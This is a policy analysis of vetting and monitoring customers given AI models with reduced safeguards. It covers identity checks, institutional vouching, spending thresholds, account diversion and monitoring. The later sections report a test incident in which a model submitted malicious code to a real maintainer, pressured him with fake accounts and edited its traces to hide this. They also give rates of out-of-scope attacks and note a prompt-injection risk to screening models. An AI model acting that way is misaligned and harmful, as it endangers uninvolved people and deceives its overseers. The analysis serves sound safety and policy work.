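On the email check, the models missed a flag they should have raised in 15.0% of cases for customers in China and in under 5% elsewhere, usually by clearing reputable researchers who used personal addresses. These percentages are shares of all email checks in a region, including those where no flag was due, so the Chinese figure may be higher partly because more of the 12 Chinese profiles had personal addresses.

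A developer could correct this by telling the model to flag every personal address, but then a larger number of honest Chinese researchers would face extra checks. It would be fairer to treat a personal address as a reason to look for other proof of affiliation. The US sanctions check was similarly ambiguous because some Chinese institutions are on some countries' lists but not others.

Acelas and colleagues also tried one fabricated customer, who claimed to work for a company with almost the same name and web address as a real Belgian biotech firm. Each of the ten combinations of model and tools caught most of the warning signs, but eight accepted the fake company, usually because the model had found accurate information about the real one. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows why a 90% score on honest customers is weak evidence of how a screener will handle liars. An applicant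 could also plant instructions for the model on a website or in a document, so Acelas and colleagues want a person to make the final decision.

### Is the stated purpose true?

Developers and DNA sellers usually ask for a written description of the planned work and compare it with the applicant's past work. Many descriptions are useless; DNA sellers told Carter and colleagues that customers often write just "research purposes". Even a detailed answer can be hard to judge. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess orders involving several different pathogens and gained new respect for the people who do this professionally.

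This check is the most expensive because it requires expert judgment. Acelas and colleagues cite an estimate that investigating the customer costs £73 for each flagged DNA order, while screening the sequence costs £0.53. Sellers also differ on what they need to know. NIST, the US standards agency, ordered DNA for use in tests that detect mpox and smallpox viruses. One seller flagged the smallpox sequence and required further customer screening. When NIST sent the same order to other sellers, their processes varied.

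A public record of similar work can speed up the decision. In May 2026, the one-person research site AppSec Santa applied to Anthropic's program, which then had a single level of access. Claude had refused to explain malware that targeted AI coding tools, and the site's author wanted help analyzing it. The application cited the site's own article on the malware and reports from three security companies. Anthropic approved it in 3 hours and 27 minutes, and Claude then answered the same question. The author guessed that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organization. This is one successful applicant's account, so it can't show how often quick reviews go wrong.

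### Why identity does not prove intent

A past record shows what someone can do and has done in public, but not what else they are doing now or what they will do after approval. The doctors whom Insys bribed to prescribe fentanyl had real licenses, and a penetration tester who sells exploits on the side can pass every check described so far.

Insiders are especially hard to stop. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that insiders can bypass verification, authorization and monitoring. An employee of a respected laboratory doesn't need a false name or a front company, and the laboratory's reputation makes the application look safer.

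Knowing who someone is still helps. The developer can exclude people with a known history of misuse and make it harder for them to return under another name. If something goes wrong, investigators know whom to look for, which should deter people who have a career to lose. It will do less to deter someone working for a hostile government that would protect them. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its identity and use-case questions are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as an addition to OpenAI's other safeguards.

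### Letting institutions vouch for their researchers

A university knows more about its scientists than an AI developer can learn from an application form. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman and colleagues propose that researchers apply for biological AI tools through their institution. The institution would confirm the researcher's identity, role and planned use, and would take responsibility for that judgment. The developer would decide which institutions to trust, with stricter standards for riskier tools. For example, a small protein model might be open to many institutions, while a model that designs whole genomes might be open only to those with proven oversight.

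Feldman and colleagues' proposal borrows from anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks identify their customers, refuse anyone on a sanctions list, look harder at risky customers and watch for suspicious transactions. Developers would refuse anyone on government exclusion lists or with a conviction under biological weapons laws. They would combine vouching with screening of the model's output and continued monitoring. They would also keep a shared list of people and institutions that had lost access for misuse, much as banks can share information about suspicious customers.

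US rules on dangerous pathogens already divide the work similarly. The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to register and to control access to the pathogens, while the government runs a security assessment of each person seeking access.

Under the proposal, independent researchers could ask an institution to sponsor them. The sponsor would vet the person and the project, and risk its own standing if the person misused the tool. Feldman and colleagues would treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That seems unfair to researchers who have no contacts at a trusted institution, or whose contacts don't want the paperwork.

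Feldman and colleagues admit that a well-funded state could set up a front institution, and that a real employee could misuse a tool slowly enough to escape notice. The scheme also can't control models that people download and run themselves. It sets no deadlines for reviews and no procedure for appeals, leaving both to whoever adopts it.

Universities also have reasons not to check their scientists carefully, because they want them to have the best tools and checks cost money. The fentanyl program relied on a similar promise from doctors that their patients were suitable, and the companies running it rarely punished anyone for breaking the rules. A developer may also be unwilling to cut off a whole university over one researcher, so universities may not take the threat seriously.

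Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, would also rely on institutions. They wrote 542 biology prompts to test which requests models refuse. In their scheme, models would refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts for nearly everyone, answer 149 dual-use prompts only for verified scientists with institutional oversight, and answer the other 144 for anybody. They list several obstacles to the middle tier:

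- Approved users may share their login details.
- Institutions vary in how they oversee research and in their capacity to monitor it.
- Intent is harder to verify than identity.
- Impostors may fake their way through the check.

Vouching helps most against impostors, since a department is unlikely to vouch for a stranger. It also makes differences in institutions' oversight matter more, because a careless institution's approval would count as much as a careful one's until something went wrong. A misuser who fails the check may still be able to use another model. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 prompts that Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse to answer for the general public, although they didn't grade the answers for accuracy.

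### What a check does to 10,000 applicants

If few applicants are malicious, most of the people that even an accurate check rejects will be honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people apply and 50 of them intend to misuse the model. A check that rejects 80% of malicious applicants and 5% of honest ones would reject 40 of the malicious applicants and admit the other 10. It would also reject about 498 of the 9,950 honest applicants, so only about 7% of the 538 people it rejects would be malicious.

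The check still cuts the share of misusers from 1 in 200 applicants to about 1 in 950 approved customers. Under the break-even rule, that is almost low enough for a tier where each honest customer gains $10,000 and each misuser causes $10 million of harm.

But a rejection is weak evidence against any one person. Developers shouldn't put rejected applicants on a shared exclusion list, and they should expect most appeals to come from honest people.

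A second check can make the program stricter or more lenient, depending on which applicants have to take it. The table assumes that both checks have the same error rates and that their errors are independent of each other.

| Arrangement | Misusers approved | Honest applicants rejected | Misusers among approved customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 0 | 1 in 200 |
| One check | 10 | 498 | About 1 in 950 |
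| Two checks; applicants must pass both | 2 | 970 | About 1 in 4,500 |
| Second check only for those who fail the first; passing either is enough | 18 | 25 | About 1 in 550 |
| One check, with up to three attempts | 24 | 1 | About 1 in 410 |

Compared with the first check alone, requiring both checks stops 8 more misusers but rejects 473 more honest people, or about 59 for each additional misuser stopped. The first check rejects about 12 honest people for each misuser it stops. The higher ratio may be reasonable for a tier that unlocks attacks on power grids but far too high for one that unlocks malware analysis. For the malware tier, it may make more sense to let applicants who fail the first check appeal by taking the second, which admits 8 more misusers than the first check alone but restores access to 473 honest applicants.

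These results depend heavily on the two checks being independent. If both reviewers look at the same website and company documents, a forgery good enough to fool one will probably fool the other. If the second check stopped only 20% of the misusers who passed the first, requiring both would leave 8 misusers instead of 2 and could still reject hundreds of honest people. The second check should therefore use a different source, such as a call to a number from an official register. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* recommends that two people independently verify a high-value request, because deceiving both at once is much harder for an attacker.

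Repeated attempts raise a misuser's chance of passing, the opposite effect of adding a second check. A misuser with a 20% chance of passing has about a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. Real attempts aren't independent, since a reviewer can compare a new application with the old one. Anthropic's seven-day wait between applications lets honest applicants who sent weak evidence try again soon, but a reviewer should ask why an applicant's employer, purpose or testing team has changed since the previous week.

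## Whether spending should count toward approval

Investigating applicants takes staff time, but a developer already knows how much each customer spends. It could save time by setting a spend threshold, which is a minimum purchase, contract or past spending required to qualify. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists one among its published requirements for the cybersecurity and biology tiers. Google previously let customers who spent enough turn off some safeguards, but these were ordinary content filters, not safeguards against help with exploits or pathogens.

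### Google's $40,000 rule

The filters on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, could block hate speech, harassment, sexual material and dangerous content. Developers could adjust how strict the filters were, but they needed Google's permission to turn off blocking completely. In an undated forum thread, *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings*, a developer posted the error message for trying this without permission. According to the message, developers could either get onto an allowlist through a Google account team or switch to monthly invoiced billing.

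Google Cloud says a business must be at least a year old and expect to spend at least $40,000 a year to get invoiced billing. In early 2025, Google's *Apply for an Invoiced Billing Account* counted past spending instead, requiring $3,500 a month for three months or $40,000 over twelve. A big enough customer could therefore apparently turn off the filters without explaining why.

The rule got in the way of some harmless projects. One user in the thread was making a game and wanted its characters to flirt, which the filters rated as high risk. The user's company was too new and spent too little to qualify. In *Gemini 1.5 Pro API blocking prompt help*, Brotis describes trying to edit a novel with a fight scene and being baffled by the $40,000 requirement. Another user replied that Brotis's problem probably came from a different filter, and that Google AI Studio, a separate service, offered the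 same setting without approval. If so, anyone could have avoided the spending threshold by switching to AI Studio, so it can't have done much to stop misuse.

Google later made the rule much less important. By July 2026, the adjustable filters were off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. Google still restricted one setting, which turns off blocking but lets the developer see the filters' risk scores.

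The type of account also affected monitoring. A 2025 version of Google Cloud's rules exempted customers on invoiced billing from having their prompts logged to detect abuse, so the same $40,000 could buy both weaker filters and less oversight. The type of contract still affects monitoring of Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), which is covered by Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Google's staff can read flagged prompts from customers on its standard online terms, but customers with a Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. Google doesn't give a minimum spend for these agreements, but large customers are presumably more likely to have one, so Google's staff would see less of what those customers are doing.

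### Conditions that favor larger customers

Anthropic's conditions are cheap to meet. Applicants to its Cyber Verification Program need a paid plan, a linked cloud account or some prepaid credits, and Anthropic states no minimum amount. The two upper tiers require an Enterprise plan or an API account. An Enterprise plan can be expensive. *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reported that customers had to commit to monthly spending based on Anthropic's estimate of their usage. But a small testing firm can apply from an API account instead, so the upper tiers don't require that commitment.

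OpenAI says that "a commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access" to Daybreak. The word "alone" leaves open whether spending can help. OpenAI lists identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly as factors. A large security vendor would do well on the last factor, but so might a volunteer who maintains widely used software.

Other programs require an existing relationship with the seller. OpenAI says institutions with a service agreement have to request an application for its Life Science Research Special Access Program from their account representative. Google's Fairwind Program, which gives governments and selected companies access to its specialized cybersecurity models, also relies on existing accounts. Google security executive Four Flynn (2026) announced it in September, with more than 650 partners, in *Proactive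 cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* directs applicants to their Google Cloud account team and refers everyone else to the instructions for becoming a Cloud customer. Being a customer isn't enough to get access, because Google also runs background checks on applicants.

Microsoft has a similar condition for turning off the content filters on the models it sells. Any customer can adjust the filters, but only customers "managed by a Microsoft account team", or enrolled in an eligible program, can apply to turn them off. In *Azure OpenAI API*, Bell (2026) describes an application from a startup that handles sensitive data. Microsoft rejected it, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and said it was not accepting applications to become a managed customer. This is one applicant's account, but it shows how an indirect condition can be worse than an explicit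 one. Google's customers knew how much they had to spend, whereas Bell's startup had no way to qualify.

### What a payment can show

One argument for counting spending is that payments can be traced, but that depends on the method of payment rather than the amount. A company that pays by bank transfer under a signed contract gives investigators an account to trace and a legal entity to pursue. A participant in the game developer's thread thought this was why Google asked for invoiced billing. A $100 transfer from a company's bank account identifies the company as well as a $40,000 one does, so an AI developer could require a bank account in the applicant's name without setting a minimum spend.

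Large customers also have more to lose. A company that has built its products on a model would suffer if the developer closed its account, so its managers should be careful about who uses the restricted tier. That risk does less to restrain a dishonest employee, whose own money isn't at stake. It also won't restrain an attacker who meets the spending threshold with a single purchase and needs the model for only a week. A long history of ordinary use is better evidence of trustworthiness than high spending, and some small customers have such a history.

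Finally, reviews cost money. If a careful review takes $1,000 of staff time, a developer loses money on a customer who spends $300 a year, while reviewing a customer who spends $100,000 is a minor expense. This is a legitimate reason to want a minimum spend, but it concerns the developer's budget and not the risk of misuse. Other sources of funding can also pay for reviews.

The main objection is that spending mostly measures an organization's size. A bank may spend millions of dollars on ordinary programming and never need an exploit. A rural hospital's two-person security team may spend very little, although an attack on the hospital could endanger patients. A hostile government could easily pay $40,000, and so could a criminal group that has collected one large ransom. A threshold would keep out many amateurs, but the attackers who get past it would tend to be the best organized.

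### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 applicants include 600 small defenders, 390 large defenders and 10 misusers. A spending threshold admits 5% of the small defenders, 90% of the large ones and 30% of the misusers. An evidence check of identity, skill and purpose admits 90% of honest applicants of either size and 20% of misusers. Each honest applicant admitted gains $10,000, and each misuser admitted causes $1 million of harm. The last row of the table assumes that the two checks make independent errors.

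| Arrangement | Small defenders approved | Large defenders approved | Misusers approved | Misusers among approved customers | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 600 | 390 | 10 | 1.0% | −$0.1 million |
| Spend threshold | 30 | 351 | 3 | 0.8% | $0.8 million |
| Evidence check | 540 | 351 | 2 | 0.2% | $6.9 million |
| Both | 27 | 316 | 0.6 on average | 0.2% | $2.8 million |

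The threshold stops 7 of the 10 misusers, but it also turns away 570 small defenders and 39 large ones, so the share of misusers among the 384 approved customers hardly falls. Assuming that large defenders benefit more than small ones wouldn't change the ranking, because the threshold and the evidence check admit the same number of large defenders.

A spending threshold costs less to run, but in this example the evidence check is the better choice unless it costs over $6,000 more per applicant. Screening customers by hand cost about $14 each in the DNA study by Acelas and colleagues. Reviewing a penetration-testing firm would cost more, but probably not hundreds of times more.

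The result depends on how many misusers can pay, which nobody has measured. For the spending threshold to match the evidence check's 0.2%, fewer than about 9% of misusers would have to pass it. Even then, it would exclude the 570 small defenders. Raising the threshold would stop more misusers but also exclude more honest customers.

A developer might instead add a spending threshold to the evidence check. That would stop 1.4 more misusers on average but reject about 548 more honest applicants, or roughly 390 for each additional misuser stopped.

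Using both checks looks more attractive if each misuser causes $10 million of harm, because every arrangement in the table then does more harm than good, and using both does the least net harm. But a second evidence check, independent of the first and with the same error rates, would do much better. It would leave about 802 honest customers and an average of 0.4 misusers, for a net benefit of about $4 million. A developer that needs stricter vetting should therefore look for another source of evidence before considering how much a customer spends.

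### When the seller sets the limits

A spend threshold would also give sales staff a stake in who gets approved, since a customer might sign a larger contract to qualify. Developers have a commercial interest in approvals even without a threshold. Axios pointed out in June 2026 that selective access lets OpenAI and Anthropic restrict dangerous capabilities and still make money from them. It also reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

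Insys, the fentanyl maker that bribed doctors, is an extreme example of how a seller's interest can undermine a safety program, and the drug wholesaler McKesson is a more ordinary one. US wholesalers have to report suspicious orders for controlled drugs, such as unusually large or frequent ones, to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). In 2008 McKesson agreed to pay $13.25 million for failing to do this, and it then set up a monitoring program that limited each pharmacy's monthly purchases of certain drugs. In 2017 it paid another $150 million to settle allegations that it hadn't followed its own program.

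DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement For Failure To Report* describes how McKesson's distribution center in Aurora, Colorado, allegedly avoided reporting orders. The center repeatedly raised pharmacies' limits, either because a pharmacy asked or because the center saw that one was about to reach its limit, and it set other limits so high that pharmacies would never reach them. In Colorado, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in five years and reported 16 as suspicious. All 16 related to a customer that McKesson had recently dropped, so reporting them put no current business at risk. At its center in Methuen, Massachusetts, according to DEA (2017), the company processed thousands of oxycodone and hydrocodone orders that were over ten times the average size, and reported none.

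Most of this is the government's account. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release*, McKesson acknowledged only that it had failed to identify or report certain orders it should have recognized as suspicious. The agreement doesn't establish that the company did this to protect sales, although that is the obvious explanation.

The case suggests that a seller may relax its limits for any customer who keeps buying. It isn't evidence that sellers favor their biggest customers, because the pharmacies involved were independents and small chains. An AI developer could therefore have the same problem even without a spend threshold. The developer does have a strong reason to be careful, since one publicized attack by an approved customer could cost it far more than that customer ever paid. But McKesson allegedly began raising the limits after it had already paid one penalty.

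### Keeping sales out of the decision

The wholesalers' later settlement with US states separates safety decisions from sales in detail. *Injunctive Relief* (2022) sets out the terms, which bind McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen for ten years. Only compliance staff or qualified outside consultants may approve new customers for controlled drugs, set their limits or suspend them. Compliance staff can't report to the sales department, and salespeople have no say in compliance staff's pay or promotion. Salespeople can't earn bonuses tied solely to controlled drugs, and they lose no pay when compliance staff cut off a customer. They must still pass on what they learn about possible violations.

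An AI developer could adopt most of these rules. Account representatives could help customers fill in the application and tell reviewers about anything suspicious, but reviewers would decide without seeing how much the customer spends. Representatives would not lose any of their bonus if a customer was rejected or later had their access revoked. These rules are especially important when applicants have to go through an account team, because a representative could otherwise put forward only the most lucrative customers. Every program should also have a public form that customers can use to apply without a representative.

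Separation doesn't remove every conflict of interest. The wholesalers' chief compliance officer may still report to the executive in charge of US drug distribution, and AI reviewers who own shares in their employer gain from its sales no matter whom they report to. The terms describe only what the wholesalers have to do, so they aren't evidence of what the rules have achieved. An outside auditor would still need to check individual decisions.

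A developer could recover the cost of reviews by charging a flat application fee, whether or not it approves the applicant. It should avoid charging only successful applicants, or charging more for use of the model with reduced safeguards, because it would then earn more by approving more people. Even a modest fee could deter volunteers and small nonprofits, so the developer should waive it for them.

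A foundation or government could also sponsor places for defenders who can't pay. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, already funds something similar for general security work. Flynn reports that it has put $36 million into 35 clinics, which have given free help to more than 1,250 US hospitals, school districts and local utilities. If clinics like these had vetted access, they could test systems for organizations too small to have a security team, and the developer would need to review 35 applicants instead of 1,250. Under Anthropic's rules, a clinic would also need approval to work for outside clients. The sponsor should have no say in who passes the review.

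Developers should also publish approval rates and waiting times by customer size. A gap between large and small customers wouldn't prove bias, because large companies are more likely to have security certificates and published annual reports. A fairer comparison would be between applicants with similar evidence, such as testing firms with the same accreditation. If small firms in that group were still rejected more often, an auditor could give a second team of reviewers the same applications with the names and spending removed, and see whether the gap disappeared.

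## Keeping access with the approved users

Even careful vetting fails if an approved user's access passes to someone who wasn't vetted. This is called diversion, and it can happen through theft, sharing or sale. The developer may not notice that a customer has shared a login, because the customer can keep using it.

### Stolen logins and keys

A thief who takes over an approved account bypasses every check on identity and purpose. Since October 1, 2026, OpenAI has therefore required individuals in Daybreak to have at least one physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. The secret stored on the key can't be copied to another device, and OpenAI verifies the key's model when the user registers it. Passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager don't meet this requirement.

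A physical key is a good defense against phishing, because a fake login page can't collect anything that works on the real one. It doesn't help if malware takes over a computer where the user is already signed in, or if the user lends the key to a friend. The rules can also lock out honest users. Those who lose their keys need a saved recovery code and have to wait 48 hours. Without the code, they may lose the account permanently, and OpenAI's support staff can't make exceptions. That is harsh, but impostors could exploit a help desk that was able to reset logins.

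Software signs in with API keys, which tend to leak because people paste them into code and configuration files. Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys reduces the damage, but a key stolen at a random moment still has three and a half days left on average, which is plenty of time to get an exploit written.

Anthropic is now abandoning these keys. Its developer console already requires customers to turn them off for the two upper tiers, and Defense Access will follow on December 15. The company recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through a service the customer already uses, such as a cloud provider, and gets a short-lived credential. An intruder who controls the machine running the program could still request new credentials.

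For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires customers to register their internet addresses and rejects requests from anywhere else. A stolen key therefore doesn't work on the thief's own computer. But the restriction doesn't stop a dishonest employee or an intruder already inside the customer's network, and it's awkward for testers who work from their clients' offices.

### Shared accounts

Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organization and Specialized Access to 25. All administrators count toward these limits, even those who do no testing. If an organization goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose the reduced safeguards until it removes the extra users. Defense Access has no default limit.

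An organization with fewer accounts is less likely to have one compromised. If each account had a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year (an invented figure), independently of the others, an organization with 25 users would have about a 12% chance of at least one compromised account. The chance would be about 31% with 75 users and about 92% with 500.

The limit applies to accounts, though, and a developer can't easily tell how many people use each one. A company with 80 testers and 75 seats has a reason to let some of them share. Physical keys make sharing less convenient, but colleagues in the same office can pass one around. A developer with a strict limit should offer a quick way to raise it, or even honest customers may share accounts.

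Both companies also separate this work from a customer's other use of their models. Anthropic doesn't allow reduced safeguards in an account's default workspace, and OpenAI doesn't allow them in the default API project. An administrator has to set up a separate space and decide who can use it, so new employees and unrelated software don't get access by accident. Anthropic recommends a separate workspace, role or cloud account for each tier. These measures depend on the administrator, who may find it easier to add a whole department than to select individual users.

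Approved organizations are especially likely to share logins with contractors, because they may want the contractors to start work before anyone has vetted them. Anthropic requires outside testing firms to apply in their own names. This takes longer than lending a firm a login, but it lets Anthropic know who is using the model.

### Resale and products built on the model

OpenAI bans Daybreak customers from reselling access, relaying other people's requests through their accounts, or building the reduced safeguards into products for outsiders. It does not publish how it enforces this ban. A ban lets a developer close a reseller's account, but the developer first has to find the reseller, mostly by spotting unusual patterns in stored traffic.

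A legitimate product can have the same effect as reselling access. Suppose an approved security company uses its account to build a chatbot, which it sells to 2,000 businesses. If customers can type whatever they like, all 2,000 can request exploits under the company's approval, although the model's developer has vetted only the company.

Anthropic deals with this by dividing external use into three types, according to how much control the customer has over the model. In a managed service, the approved firm's staff use the model on the client's behalf. They can refuse a suspicious job, and their working hours limit how much they can produce, but the firm still decides which clients to trust.

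A constrained product lets customers use a defensive tool, such as one that scans their code and lists the flaws, without directing the model or seeing its raw output. No employee reviews each result. Anthropic accepts these products only at the Defense Access level and only with data retention on. How well the constraint works depends on the product's design. A customer who can't type a prompt may still supply the code that the model reads, and that code could contain instructions. An attacker could also submit someone else's code and use the list of flaws.

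Anthropic doesn't yet accept unconstrained products, which include any tool that lets customers prompt the model. It gives no reason, but it is probably concerned that the approved firm would be reselling access to the model. Anthropic would then have to vet each customer itself or rely on the firm to do it.

Some outside platforms that run on Claude already give their users an enrollment link to apply to Anthropic for Defense or Red Team Access. This could eventually work for unconstrained products too, although few small businesses would want to go through a security review to use a chatbot.

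Anthropic must approve each service or product separately, and it aims to decide in about a week. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the program. OpenAI does not let firms serve outside customers through Daybreak and directs those that want to do so to a separate partner program.

### Unauthorized access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a small group in a private Discord channel gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organizations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they got in on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic and that information from an earlier breach at the training-data startup Mercor also helped the group get in.

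The group had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Most of the details come from the group, so they may be incomplete or wrong.

Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), blamed the breach on a third-party contractor and shared credentials, and called it "almost disappointing in its ordinariness". None of the reports attributed the breach to a Glasswing partner. Stricter vetting of customers would not have helped, because the access came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. A developer that requires physical keys, named users and network restrictions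 from its customers should require at least as much from its contractors, who may be able to reach the same models without applying to any program.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

Access can also lead to harm when it stays with an honest, competent user. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' classifiers, and it had left internet access open so that the models would have the resources a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, 43 of them with Mythos 5. A model acted against real people or organizations in 10 runs, nine with Mythos 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol.

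In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

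The unsanctioned actions began on July 25. AISI noticed them on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI stresses that nobody could buy the models in the configurations it tested. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Glasswing partners had something similar, a version of Mythos 5 that also lacked Fable 5's classifiers.

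AISI's choices made the behavior more likely. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task had no solution within its intended limits. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

#### Would clearer instructions have been enough?

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the worst run with simulated tools, so that the model's actions could not affect a real person. During long tasks, a model's software periodically summarises the work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let Mythos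 5 continue or asked it directly whether the attack would be harmful and out of scope.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. Asking a model whether an action is acceptable therefore seems to be a poor way to predict whether the model will take that action. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 samples, so a clear prohibition helped a great deal but wasn't reliable. The prohibition might have worked better in the customer's original instructions, where such limits usually appear.

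The researchers then gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges with a specified target and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. The table also shows where each model has been available with reduced safeguards.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Availability with reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Project Glasswing, from June 2026 |
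| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Daybreak Red |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Anthropic's single-level program, until October |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Daybreak Blue and Red |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Anthropic's single-level program, until October |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | All three Anthropic tiers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | All three Anthropic tiers |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Daybreak Blue and Red |

These figures come from challenges designed to tempt the models, so they don't predict how often an ordinary customer would have this problem. They may also make the newer Anthropic models look better than they are, because those models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were taking an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether those models had become better behaved or just better at recognizing tests. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated,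 so it might act differently on a real network.

When they stopped, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore less reassuring, because it might have attacked if there had been an easier route. The results also suggest that technical barriers can stop a model when its own judgment doesn't.

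### Isolating the model's work

Any sensible vetting process would have approved AISI. Its staff were identifiable experts with a legitimate purpose, and the developers had trusted them to work without classifiers. But developers learn little about what a model will do while working for a customer by vetting that customer. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

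For work that involves running exploits, a tier should therefore require an isolated environment, meaning a copy of the target system on a network that can't reach anything else. AISI had allowed internet access partly so that models could download tools, but a customer can install most of those in advance. If a task needs outside access, the customer can allow specific addresses and block the rest.

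Customers also have to check that the isolation works. In September Anthropic described four earlier incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude during tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. A simple check before each run, such as confirming that a harmless request to an outside website fails, would catch many such errors.

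A person or an automatic system also needs to watch the agent and be able to stop it. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the year's incidents had different causes, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests.

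Anthropic requires controls on outgoing network traffic for Red Team Access and Specialized Access, but it relies on the customer's attestation and doesn't publish what the controls have to block. It doesn't require them for Defense Access, even though users in that tier may run exploits to confirm vulnerabilities. It would be safer to require isolation for any agent that runs exploit code, whatever the customer's tier.

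Isolation won't suit every job. A penetration tester hired to examine a hospital's live network can't do all the work on a copy. For the live work, the tester can limit the agent to the addresses in the contract and require a person's approval before it contacts anyone or creates an account. The agent could still damage the systems it has permission to test. Independent researchers may lack the time or skill to build a secure environment, so a developer that requires one should consider hosting it for them.

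## Monitoring and auditing approved customers

Much of what a developer knows about an approved customer comes from the customer's own statements. To test them, the developer can monitor how the customer uses the model, mostly with automatic systems, and recheck whether the customer still meets the admission criteria. It can also audit whether the security controls the customer attested to exist and whether the customer's work matches its stated purpose.

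The table suggests how to divide the work. The intervals are based on judgment, because AI developers have published little evidence about which ones are effective.

| Activity | What to collect | How often | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Prompts, answers, the agent's actions, login and network records, classifier results | Continuously, with at least 30 days of history | Automatic systems, then a few trained reviewers for flagged cases |
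| Rechecking | List of users, ownership, registration, certificates, matches with sanctions lists | Sanctions lists weekly, users quarterly, the rest yearly and after any merger or change of purpose | The team that approves applicants |
| Audit | Contracts, system owners' permission for tests, security settings, a sample of sessions | Throughout the year, for a sample of customers | An auditor independent of sales |

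Neither monitoring nor auditing can replace the other. Monitoring may show that a customer asked for an exploit against a hospital's server, but not whether the hospital had agreed to the test. An auditor can ask to see the contract, but probably months after any attack.

### Why fewer blocks call for more monitoring

Suppose a classifier blocks 90 of every 100 harmful requests. If the developer turns it off for approved customers, all 100 get through. To be as safe as before, the developer would then have to detect 90 of them in time to prevent harm. That is difficult when an attacker can use an exploit within minutes of receiving it.

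Approval makes the usual warning signs less informative. A request for a working exploit stands out when it comes from an ordinary user, but a penetration tester may send dozens in a day. The monitoring system therefore needs a record of each customer's tier and normal work. Better signs of trouble would be a target outside the customer's contracts, a login from an unfamiliar country, or a sudden jump in activity at night.

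### Misuse spread over many sessions

Some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed separately. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or which security tools could detect it. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organizations. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

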